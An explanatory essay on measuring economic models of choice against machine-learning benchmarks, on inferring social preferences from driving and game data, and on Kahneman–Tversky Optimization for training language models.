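Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a model's prediction error with two benchmarks. One is the error of a naive rule, such as always guessing the average. The other is the lowest error that any rule could achieve with the same information. A model's completeness is the share of the gap that it closes:

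completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

Suppose researchers want to predict gifts in dictator games with different payoffs. The average error is 10 for the naive rule, 7 for the model, and 6 for the best possible rule. The model removes only 30 percent of the naive rule's error, but its completeness is 75 percent because it removes 3 of the 4 points that the best rule removes. If many people play each game, researchers can easily find the best rule by averaging the responses to each game. Otherwise, they often use a flexible machine-learning algorithm as a stand-in for the best rule.

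The best rule can use only the variables that researchers recorded. In Charness and Rabin's games, a model based on payoffs could reach 100 percent completeness on a dataset that left out what player A had given up, and still fail to account for reciprocity. Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that an incomplete model may need a better formula, but a nearly complete one can improve only if researchers measure new variables.

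Restrictiveness is a measure of how much a model rules out. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), Fudenberg, Gao and Liang generate random, made-up responses and see how closely the model can fit them:

restrictiveness = (model's average error on made-up data) / (naive rule's average error on made-up data)

The model gets its best-fitting parameters for each made-up dataset. If the naive rule has an average error of 20 and the model has an average error of 5, restrictiveness is 5/20, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits random data no better than the naive rule.

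Liang reports that a popular version of prospect theory scores only 0.28 on a measure of how much it rules out for lotteries with two prizes. It fits people's valuations of these lotteries almost as well as any rule could, but it would also have fitted many other patterns fairly well. It rules out more when lotteries have more prizes, so a good fit to those lotteries would be better evidence that its structure is right.

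Transfer error is the error a model makes in one domain after researchers have fitted it in another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, also divide it by two other errors:

normalised transfer error = transfer error / lowest error of any method fitted to the new domain

transfer deterioration = transfer error / the same model's error when fitted to the new domain

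Suppose the dictator-game model has an error of 9 in a new population. If the best available method would have an error of 6 after training on that population, the normalised transfer error is 1.5. If refitting the original model would reduce its error to 7.5, the transfer deterioration is 1.2. A model with a high transfer error but little deterioration would fit the new domain poorly even after refitting.

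### Predicting how other people value lotteries

Andrews and colleagues used these measures to compare economic models with machine-learning algorithms. They collected data from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, including 30 from a single study of different countries. Each group supplied between 72 and 8,906 observations. Participants had stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a lottery with two possible prizes.

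The economic models were expected utility, which had one free parameter, and several versions of prospect theory, which had up to four. The other two models were "black boxes", algorithms whose predictions don't come from an explicit theory of choice. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no tests, then predicts a single value for each group. The other was kernel regression, which averages the values observed for other lotteries, giving more weight to similar ones.

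When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same group of people, both black boxes had lower errors than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small. On average, the full version of prospect theory had 1.06 times the error of the random forest, and expected utility had 1.21 times the error.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict the valuations of another. Across all pairs of groups, the middle 90 percent of normalised transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse. Its error was sometimes far higher than prospect theory's and rarely far lower.

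The economic models transferred better than the black boxes only when the lotteries changed. In the study of different countries, almost all the groups had valued the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only those groups, the ranges of transfer error were practically the same for all methods. So the black boxes' disadvantage can't be due only to their having learned quirks of the people they were trained on.

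Their simplified example shows why. The training data contain one lottery, an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing, which people value at 3 dollars. Expected utility fits this with a suitable degree of risk aversion, and a decision tree fits it by predicting 3 dollars for everything. If another group values the same lottery at 4 dollars, both methods are wrong by 1 dollar. A second lottery offers a 10 percent chance of 20 dollars and pays 10 dollars otherwise, and people value it at 11 dollars. Expected utility predicts just under 11 dollars, but the tree still predicts 3 dollars, which is less than the smallest prize.

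The real data fit this explanation. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When one of these groups supplied the training data, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times when the training data came from another group. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap, so varied data can partly replace a theory.

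A formula therefore helps most when the choices are new, and may not help at all when only the people are new. This is good evidence about models of risk, and Liang cites a similar result from Gechter and colleagues, in which economic models produced better recommendations than black boxes for cash-transfer programmes in new places. Neither study tested social preferences. Prospect theory transferred well because people seem to value new lotteries much as they value old ones. A formula for envy and guilt would have the same advantage only if these motives worked the same way in new games, and the results from Blanco and colleagues' students and List's dictators suggest that they often don't.

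### Charging social-preference models for flexibility

Completeness and restrictiveness can rank two models in opposite orders, and neither measure determines how much flexibility a better fit is worth. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, puts fit and flexibility on one scale, the number of bits needed to describe the data. He applies the method to data from the 96 students in Miettinen and colleagues' sequential prisoner's dilemma.

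Each student chose a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection, which makes eight possible strategies. Describing one of eight equally likely strategies takes 3 bits, the answers to three yes-or-no questions. A model that makes the student's actual strategy more probable reduces the number of bits, but Cueva adds a charge for all the strategies that the model could have fitted:

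description length = −log₂ P(actual strategy) + log₂ Σ P(strategy *s*)

The sum is over all eight strategies, and each probability is the highest the model can give that strategy with any choice of weights.

Inequity aversion without choice noise allows three of the eight strategies. With the right weights, it gives any one of these a probability of 1, while every other strategy gets 1/8. Half of the students used one of the other strategies, which adds 3 bits for each of them, or 1.5 bits on average across all students. The penalty for flexibility is log₂(3 + 5/8), or 1.86 bits, bringing the total to 3.36 bits. This is worse than the 3 bits from assuming that all eight strategies are equally likely.

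Choice noise improves every model, because a strategy that is nearly optimal then takes fewer bits than one that makes no sense. The last column of the table includes it, with Cueva's results converted to bits:

| Model | Free weights | Strategies allowed | Students covered | Bits per student, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 1 of 8 | 14% | 3.16 |
| Altruism | 1 | 3 of 8 | 22% | 3.73 |
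| Kantian morality | 1 | 3 of 8 | 55% | 2.68 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 3.12 |
| Charness–Rabin weights, without reciprocity | 2 | 4 of 8 | 56% | 2.99 |
| Uniform guess | 0 | – | – | 3.00 |

In the Kantian morality model, a person puts some weight on what would happen if everyone acted as she does. It was the only model that clearly beat the uniform guess. Someone who knew exactly how common each strategy was would need about 2.29 bits per student, so the Kantian model achieves a little under half of the possible reduction in bits.

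The result for inequity aversion depends heavily on Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, which Cueva kept, that the envy weight α is at least as large as the guilt weight β. The most common strategy, which 33 students chose, was to cooperate as first mover and copy the other player as second mover. Someone who repays cooperation must have a high β. Under Cueva's assumption α is then high too, which makes that person too afraid of falling behind to cooperate first. Neither Blanco and colleagues' data nor Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis supports the assumption.

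Without this assumption, inequity aversion would allow the fourth strategy and cover 84 percent of the students. Even with no choice noise, it would need only 2.64 bits per student, slightly fewer than the Kantian model needs with noise. Dropping an assumption after seeing which choices it excludes is normally suspicious, but other experiments had already contradicted this one.

The ranking also depends on what first movers are assumed to expect. Cueva assumed that they all knew how often second movers cooperated, which was 47 percent of the time after cooperation and 16 percent after defection. Miettinen and colleagues instead used each student's reported expectations, and the selfish model then accounted for about 28 percent of students rather than 14 percent. Because the comparison covers 96 students and one simple game, it is better evidence that flexibility matters than that people are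 Kantians.

### Why counting parameters misleads

Economists often penalise flexibility by counting a model's free parameters, as the standard criteria AIC and BIC do. But in the prisoner's dilemma, this count doesn't determine how many strategies a model allows. Altruism has one free parameter and inequity aversion has two, yet both allow three strategies. The Charness–Rabin model also has two parameters but allows four strategies.

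Cueva simulated valuations of 50 lotteries using two theories with two parameters each. The first is a version of expected utility in which both parameters affect the curvature of the utility function, so changing one has much the same effect as changing the other. In the second, people value money linearly but distort probabilities, and the two parameters change the distortion in different ways. The second theory can therefore fit many more patterns, including much of the noise in data generated by the first. When expected utility had generated the data, AIC and BIC selected it in only 48 percent of simulations, no better than chance, while description length selected it in 99 percent.

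Cross-validation, a form of out-of-sample testing, can pick the wrong model when the experiment provides little information about the right one, even though a model that has merely fitted noise should predict badly on new data.

In another simulation, people had a curved utility function, but all the prizes were so similar that the curvature hardly affected their valuations. Estimates of the curvature varied widely with the noise in the training data, which made the true model's predictions unstable. A false model, in which people distorted probabilities instead, gave steadier predictions because the probabilities in the experiment varied a lot. Cross-validation chose the true model only 56 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the probability model was the true one. Cueva found a similar bias in simulated choices between earlier and later payments, but did not test cross-validation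 on the prisoner's dilemma.

The false model may predict more valuations of the same kind well, but its predictions go wrong when the prizes vary because it is based on the wrong cause of people's caution. Similarly, a value learner that inferred the wrong motive could still pass a test on held-out choices.

### What large datasets revealed

With enough data, researchers can use neural networks to find what a theory has left out. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices between pairs of gambles in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They built a series of networks with fewer and fewer assumptions, rather than a single unrestricted one, and measured how often each predicted which gamble most people would choose in problems it had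 not been trained on.

| What the network could learn | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Any utility function for money (expected utility) | 81.41% |
| Any utility function and any distortion of probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.33% |
| Anything, including effects of one gamble on the value of the other | 84.81% |

A network that valued each gamble separately, but could combine prizes and probabilities in any way, predicted people's choices better than prospect theory. Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other brought the largest improvement. People's valuations therefore seem to depend on the available options, much as dictators' choices do in List's experiment.

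Peterson and colleagues then tried to turn what the unrestricted network had learned into a theory. Their model has two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and it mixes them differently depending on the pair of gambles. One of the utility functions shows clear loss aversion. The largest and smallest prizes and how much the prizes varied best predicted which utility function people were using. The model predicted 84.15 percent of majority choices, nearly as many as the unrestricted network, and needed less data.

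Some of the apparent context effect may be due to participants' carelessness. The unrestricted network improved on the older theories most in two kinds of problem, one of which offered a gamble whose every prize was better than every prize in the other gamble. Participants in this online experiment chose the worse gamble more often than laboratory data would suggest. Networks trained on the online choices also predict laboratory choices less accurately than new online choices. A network trained on laboratory data can account for more than half of the difference between the two datasets if it assumes that some online participants guessed and the others made more errors. A network trained on thousands of problems can therefore still learn features of how researchers collected the data.

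The networks' advantage also depends on how much data there is. With as few problems as earlier experiments had, the established theories predicted better than the more flexible networks. For small datasets, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) recommends giving a good behavioural model's predictions to a machine-learning algorithm as one of its inputs. A better behavioural model is likely to improve the combined predictions.

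Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, applied a similar approach to games. They recorded 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people in 2,416 two-player games. Each player had two options and could earn a bonus of at most 50 cents. The researchers measured completeness with random guessing as the naive rule and a neural network in place of the best possible rule.

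Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best reply to the other's choice, had a completeness of 24 percent. A model with limited reasoning about the other player, choice noise and risk aversion reached 82 percent with the same parameters in every game. When Zhu and colleagues let a network set the amount of noise separately for each game, completeness rose to 96 percent. The context missing from the fixed-parameter model was mostly the difficulty of the game. Zhu and colleagues built an index of difficulty from features of the payoffs. In 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain when the index was higher, although both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

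A value learner that uses the logit rule with a single noise setting can confuse a harder choice with a smaller difference in value. Suppose one option is worth 2 units more than another in both an easy problem and a hard one. A person chooses the better option 88 percent of the time in the easy problem, where *k* = 1, but only 73 percent of the time in the hard one, where *k* = 0.5. A learner that assumed *k* = 1 in both would estimate the difference in the hard problem at only 1 unit.

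Zhu and colleagues may also have mistaken social preferences for noise. Their models assume that players care only about their own payoffs, and their difficulty index includes inequality between the players' payoffs as a feature. If some players gave up money to avoid an unequal outcome, the models would have treated those choices as noise. Someone could test this on the data by adding a social-preference term to the utility function and checking how much of the noise it explains.

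Both of these large studies mainly tested their models on problems generated in the same way as the training problems, so neither tested transfer as Andrews and colleagues did. Flexible networks do best in such tests. But an explicit theory can sometimes replace part of a black-box network without reducing accuracy. *ElementaryNet* (2025) describes a network that can't represent reasoning about what other players will do. On its own, it predicts play far less accurately than GameNet, an earlier and less restricted network. When the researchers add an explicit model of strategic reasoning, in which players respond to the network's predictions, the two are equally accurate.

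Liang describes an earlier case in which the theory also predicted new data well. She and Fudenberg looked at games in which a machine-learning algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and a simple model of strategic reasoning did not. In these games, people chose as if they were averse to risk, which the simple model did not allow for. With risk aversion added, the model matched the algorithm on the existing data and predicted play well in other games.

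## Inferring social preferences from drivers and game players

Economists usually collect all of a person's choices before they fit social weights to them, but a value learner that works alongside people has to estimate the weights as it goes. One such system estimates how considerate a driver is from the movement of her car. Another model describes how players in repeated games work out each other's motives. Both start with a utility function and estimate its weights for each person, so they can only find motives the function includes.

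### One angle per driver

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person cares about other people's outcomes relative to her own. They usually measure it by having people divide points with a stranger, and often express it as an angle. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used this angle, φ, in a driver's utility function:

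U = cos(φ) × *r*_self + sin(φ) × *r*_other

The rewards *r* depend on factors such as delay, comfort and the distance between cars. When the angle φ is 0 degrees, a driver cares only about her own reward. At 45 degrees she weighs both drivers' rewards equally, and at 90 degrees she cares only about the other driver's. At −45 degrees she is competitive and wants to increase her reward relative to the other driver's. Suppose that slowing down reduces her reward by 2 and increases a merging driver's by 3. She slows down if 3 sin(φ) is greater than 2 cos(φ), which requires an angle above about 34 degrees.

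For angles between −90 and 90 degrees, the formula amounts to her own reward plus tan(φ) times the other driver's. The angle is therefore a single weight that stays the same whether she is ahead or behind. The strongly altruistic students in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment cared much more about someone poorer than about someone richer. Their weights correspond to an angle of 41 degrees towards someone poorer and 11 degrees towards someone richer. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gives the usual range for a "prosocial" person as 22.45 to 57.15 degrees, so these students would be prosocial when ahead and individualistic when behind.

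### Predicting highway merges

Schwarting and colleagues treat traffic as a game in which each driver maximises her utility given what the others do. To estimate a driver's angle, their system predicts the path her car would take at each of several candidate angles, and assigns higher probability to angles whose predicted paths are closer to the real one. It then uses the most likely angle to predict her next movements, and repeats the process as the cars move.

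They tested the method on 92 merges from recordings of US Highway 101. The table gives the mean squared error in predicted positions, relative to the simplest model.

| Model of the drivers | Error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, but all are selfish | 0.947 |
| Best constant angle for each merge | 0.821 |
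| Angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The full system reduced the error by 25 percent. Modelling the interaction accounted for 5 points of that, and the angle for the other 20. Because these are squared errors, the typical error in distance fell by only about 13 percent. Schwarting and colleagues also learned the reward functions from the same recordings.

The updated angle predicted best, but it changed too quickly to be a personality trait. In one merge, the car in the destination lane left too little room, and the system estimated that its driver was selfish. About three seconds later, the car dropped back and the estimate became more prosocial. Once the other car had merged, the driver closed the gap and the estimate returned to selfish. It seems more likely that the situation changed in a way the reward function didn't fully capture than that the driver's preferences changed twice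 in a few seconds.

Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than the others (p < 0.002). This difference probably has more to do with the task than with the drivers' personalities, since the same person may merge at one junction and not at the next. A driver whose lane is about to end has to push in somewhere, and if the reward function understates that urgency, the system will infer competitiveness instead.

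The angle is also hard to estimate when cars barely affect each other. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80 degrees, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars were competing for space. It was uncertain beforehand and drifted from the true value afterwards.

### Later uses of the angle

In some later systems, designers choose the angle to set how considerate the automated vehicle itself should be, instead of using it to infer anyone's values. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) does this for vehicles that meet pedestrians. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that traffic as a whole does best when the vehicle is neither fully selfish nor fully altruistic.

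Other researchers have tried to separate motives that the angle combines. *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) gives each driver one hidden parameter for personal goals and another for cooperativeness, so that an unusual goal need not be mistaken for selfishness. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anybody's safety, including her own. It also argues that drivers don't know other people's destinations, so they can take account only of things they can infer, such as safety and comfort.

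*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) keeps the single angle and uses it to guide a neural network that predicts cars' paths. Updating each driver's angle, rather than fixing it at 45 degrees, reduced the average error slightly, from 0.31 to 0.28 metres on American highway data and from 0.28 to 0.24 metres on German data.

In one merge, the researchers' estimate of the angle for a driver who made room rose to about 135 degrees, which they describe as strong altruism. But their formula weights the driver's own reward by the cosine of the angle, which is negative at 135 degrees, so it describes someone who wants to make herself worse off. An estimated angle can improve predictions even if it isn't a believable description of what a driver wants.

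*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) calculates the angle directly from the rewards that two players' movements produce at each moment. A player who is making little progress gets a higher, more "altruistic" angle, even if she has given nothing up.

### Updating a belief after one choice

The 2026 version of *Inferring Hidden Motives*, by Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, studies how people learn about each other's preferences. Their Utility Bayesian Model represents an observer who is unsure of another person's weights and revises her beliefs after each choice that person makes.

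Suppose an observer thinks a chooser's utility is her own payoff plus *w* times the other player's, and that *w* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. The chooser can take 4 points and leave the other player with 1, or take 3 and leave the other player with 4. She chooses the second option.

- The generous option is worth 3*w* − 1 more than the other one. That is −1 if *w* is 0 and 0.5 if *w* is 0.5.
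- Under the logit rule with *k* = 1, she would choose it 26.9 percent of the time if *w* is 0 and 62.2 percent of the time if *w* is 0.5.
- The observer multiplies each of these probabilities by her initial belief in that weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Her new belief that *w* is 0.5, called the posterior, is 0.5 × 0.622 / (0.5 × 0.622 + 0.5 × 0.269), or about 70 percent.

The result depends on how much noise she assumes. With *k* = 3, the same choice would raise her belief to almost 95 percent. When she updates on the next choice, she starts from 70 percent.

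The full model does this for many combinations of weights at once. In simulations, the correlation between observers' estimates of altruism and the true values reached 0.89 after 24 choices. Observers learned more slowly when they started out confident or when the chooser was erratic.

To test the model on people, Stanley and colleagues had 83 students predict the choices of four computer-controlled characters. One character valued both players' payoffs equally, one was selfish, one was competitive, and one tried to lower its own payoff. The researchers then measured how well different models of learning matched the students' predictions. Lower scores are better:

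| Model of the observer | Score |
|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 |
| Best model in which other people belong to one of a few types | about 8,470 |
| Never learns from new choices | 10,684 |
| Uses only the latest choice | 12,058 |
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |
| Assumes everyone is altruistic, selfish or competitive | 16,905 |

Stanley and colleagues tried more than 15,000 sets of types, and none came close to the continuous model. This is compatible with Bruhin and colleagues' finding that three types predicted students' choices as well as individual weights did, because Stanley and colleagues tested how people imagine others, not how to predict what people do. The models' scores measure fit, because the researchers fitted each observer's initial beliefs to the same predictions they used for scoring.

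### Motives that narrow payoff sets hide

Guilt could also explain the generous choice in the worked example. Someone with no altruism or envy but a guilt weight of 0.5 would value the 4–1 split at 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and the 3–4 split at 3. The difference is again 0.5, so the observer could not tell her from the altruist. A choice between 3–3 and 3–5 splits would help distinguish them, because the altruist prefers 3–5 while the guilty player is indifferent.

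Stanley and colleagues argue that economists missed such distinctions because they fitted a few familiar formulas to narrow sets of payoffs. In an ordinary dictator game, each dollar a richer player gives away also reduces her lead by two dollars, so an altruism weight of 0.4 and a guilt weight of 0.2 predict the same gifts.

In their second experiment, 73 students took turns making and predicting choices in games with two options. The researchers drew each of the four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which gives 5⁴ = 625 possible games. They compared 526 utility functions. The top-ranked function has separate weights for a person's own payoff, the other player's payoff, envy and guilt, plus three exponents that let large differences count for more or less than in proportion to their size. The original Fehr–Schmidt formula ranked 292nd.

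Varied payoffs clearly help, but Stanley and colleagues' ranking of the functions by BIC is less convincing. For the winning model, they fitted seven parameters to each student, 511 parameters in all, but applied the penalty for free parameters to only seven. If they had applied it to all 511, then by their published figures the best two-parameter model (altruism with curved payoffs) and the best three-parameter model (a curved version of Fehr–Schmidt) would both easily beat the winner.

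Even all 625 games cannot separate the four weights if utility is linear. These two people would make the same choices in every game:

| | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Envy | Guilt | Utility of 5 for self, 1 for other | Utility of 1 for self, 5 for other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Second person | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The first is more envious than guilty, and the second is the reverse. Only the exponents distinguish them, and two of the three exponents are hard to estimate. When the researchers simulated players with known parameters, the correlation between true and estimated values was below 0.4 for each of those two.

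This matters for one of their main findings, that guilt outweighs envy. The average weights were 0.26 for guilt and 0.02 for envy, and 68 percent of students had a larger weight for guilt. Their simulations suggest that the average guilt weight is accurate if the seven-parameter model is right. But when they used linear utility to compare a mostly envious player with a mostly guilty one, the better fit to the data depended on the weights they assumed for the two players' payoffs.

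They also report that people value their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. That figure averages the ratios of only 30 students, and a few people with almost no altruism can raise such an average. In the same group, the weight on one's own payoff averaged 75.5 percent of the two weights combined, a ratio of about three to one.

A third of the students put a negative weight on the other player's payoff. Stanley and colleagues take this as evidence that spite is common, but they acknowledge that some of the spite may be strategic, since players could meet again. The students had only eight seconds for each choice and received course credit rather than money.

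### What the learners hold fixed

Neither learner's utility function has a term for how the other person behaved earlier or for group identity. If a driver makes room for cars that signal and blocks cars that push in, the driving system would estimate a generous angle in one merge and a competitive one in the next. The Utility Bayesian Model assumes constant weights, so it would estimate intermediate ones.

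Stanley and colleagues tested reference points. When they allowed two utility functions instead of one, the second measured gains and losses relative to 3 points and fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the function that fitted best overall. The average payoff was 3 points, so students may have expected to get roughly that much. The main model may therefore have the wrong form for about half of them, as well as imprecise weights.

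There is little evidence that either learner can predict behaviour outside the task it was fitted to. Schwarting and colleagues also applied their system to left turns across traffic, but only in simulations where they had assigned the other drivers' angles. Zhou and colleagues held back a fifth of their clips for testing, but these came from the same datasets as the training clips. Stanley and colleagues did not test their model in another game, and say it remains an open question whether their findings extend beyond choices of this kind.

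The psychologists' original measure, social value orientation, has better support. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* cites Thielmann and colleagues (2020), who found that it had the strongest correlation with people's decisions in social dilemmas. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), researchers gave a language model a person's choices from six point-division tasks and asked it to predict what that person would do in a different game. According to the title, this information brought the predictions closer to real behaviour.

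Both of those tasks are games, unlike a highway merge. Schwarting told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that people's cooperative or competitive tendencies often carry over into their driving. This can't be tested with the highway recordings, because they don't show how the drivers behave elsewhere. A direct test would be to have people divide points with a stranger and then record how they merge.

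## Kahneman–Tversky Optimization: prospect theory in language-model training

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains language models on single answers marked good or bad. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues based the method on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. KTO builds one fixed value function into the training objective and estimates nothing about individuals, unlike the systems that infer how considerate a driver or a game player is.

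### From pairs of answers to single answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same pairs of answers as a reward model but adjusts the chatbot directly, so that preferred answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. The loss for each pair, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(β × [*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)])

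where *r* is an answer's implied reward, β is a scaling factor and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) is the S-shaped curve of the logit rule.

DPO still needs two answers to the same prompt and a judgment about which is better. Most user feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which is cheaper to collect. KTO can use this feedback without pairing answers.

### The loss, step by step

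1. The implied reward is *r* = log(P_new / P_start), where P_new is the probability that the model in training gives the answer and P_start is the probability that the starting model does. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely.
2. The reference point, *z*₀, is the average implied reward of the answers that the model in training would give. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Generating new answers is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt. They average the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero.
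3. The value of a good answer is λ_D × σ(β(*r* − *z*₀)), and the value of a bad one is λ_U × σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*)). The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable answers, and β determines how quickly the curve flattens.
4. The loss is the answer's weight minus its value.

Suppose training has made an answer 20 times as likely, so *r* is about 3. Let *z*₀ = 1, β = 0.5 and both weights be 1. If the answer is good, its value is σ(0.5 × 2) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. If it is bad, its value is 0.27 and the loss is 0.73.

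Making the good answer 55 times as likely would raise *r* to 4 and reduce the loss to 0.18. But if the change also raised the reference point to 2, the loss would stay at 0.27. The model therefore has to learn what distinguishes good answers, because making all kinds of answers more likely doesn't reduce the loss.

### The original results

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. For KTO, they split each preference pair into one good and one bad answer. The two methods did about equally well when the models were first trained to imitate good answers. Without that step, KTO did better on the three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. Models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. The smaller Pythia models showed no significant difference.

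In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5 percent of a set of school maths problems after KTO and 40.0 percent after DPO. But on questions in several languages, it scored 31.2 after KTO and 36.5 after DPO. Human judges preferred KTO's answers to existing reference answers in 72.9 percent of 214 comparisons, against 62.1 percent for DPO.

KTO also worked with very unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away 90 percent of the good answers, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data.

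### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons have mostly favoured DPO over KTO, by small margins. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes a small language model whose developers tried both methods, found DPO consistently better and chose it. *ConfPO* (2025) lists KTO among several alternatives that show no consistent advantage over DPO.

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared the methods on a fixed dataset ("offline") and on answers the model generated during training ("online"). *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied them to three small models already trained to follow instructions.

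| Comparison | Measure | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, offline | win rate, adjusted for length | 17.4% | 18.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, online | win rate, adjusted for length | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Sinha and colleagues, SmolLM3 3B | score out of 10 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Sinha and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | score out of 10 | 6.31 | 6.45 |
| Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | score out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.39 |

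Any one of these gaps could be due to chance. Sinha and colleagues' models also scored slightly higher before KTO than after it (4.84, 6.33 and 7.35), so there was little improvement for their test to measure.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested APO-Zero, a method that two of KTO's authors helped to develop, but not KTO itself. Apart from a constant, APO-Zero's loss is the same as KTO's with equal weights and a reference point of zero. After careful tuning, APO-Zero was slightly better than DPO at summarising Reddit posts (92.6 against 91.2 percent wins). On a harder test with an 8-billion-parameter model, it won 17.3 percent of comparisons and DPO won 19.0 percent. All four methods that compared answers within a pair did better on that test than all four that scored answers separately.

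These experiments used paired data, which suits DPO. KTO remains useful where the data naturally has a separate label for each output. *Step-KTO* (2025) extends it to right-or-wrong labels on individual steps of mathematical reasoning, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts it to feedback from running code.

### Adding distorted probabilities

Prospect theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. They give extreme outcomes too much weight, so a 20 percent chance of the top prize might feel like 30 percent. Ethayarajh and colleagues left this function out of KTO because people never see a language model's full range of probabilities. *Humanline*, which shares two authors with KTO, restores it, assuming that people misjudge probabilities for text in the same way as for money.

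The method makes two changes to an existing loss. Every few steps, it replaces the starting model with a recent version of the model in training, so the standard of comparison moves. It also caps the ratio of each token's probabilities under the two models, which limits how much any single token (a word or part of a word) can contribute. With these changes, offline KTO's length-adjusted win rate rose from 17.4 to 22.2 percent, almost matching online KTO. Its unadjusted win rate rose only from 14.1 to 14.7 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for online KTO.

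The link to human perception is loose. Liu and colleagues prove that capping is a special case of sampling with distorted probabilities, but in the proof a parameter grows without limit, while in their model of human perception it lies between 0 and 1. Most of the improvement came from updating the starting model, not from capping. The changes also helped when Liu and colleagues trained a model on maths problems, where an answer is right or wrong however people perceive its probability. They suggest that this may be because the model still reasons in human language.

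### How much of prospect theory is left?

Tversky and Kahneman's value function raises gains and losses to a power, typically 0.88. This power curve caused numerical problems in training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic curve. Both curves show diminishing sensitivity, but only the logistic curve has a ceiling and a floor.

Loss aversion is optional in KTO. Both weights are 1 by default, so the value of a bad answer exactly mirrors that of a good one. Even so, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by saying that people react more strongly to losses, and then gives the equal default weights. Sinha and colleagues found that KTO made good and bad answers easier to tell apart inside the model than the other methods did, and they also attribute this to loss aversion.

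Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests suggest that loss aversion can harm performance. When they gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, close to the average λ in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, the maths score fell from 53.5 to 47.0 percent and the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 30.5 percent, although a programming score rose slightly. They recommend giving good answers the same total weight as bad ones or up to 50 percent more, except in tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more. Developers therefore set the weights according to their own priorities rather than the raters' feelings about losses.

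KTO's weights also depend on whether an answer is labelled good or bad, whereas in prospect theory λ depends on whether an outcome falls above or below the reference point. An answer labelled good that has become less likely is on the loss side of KTO's curve but keeps the weight for good answers.

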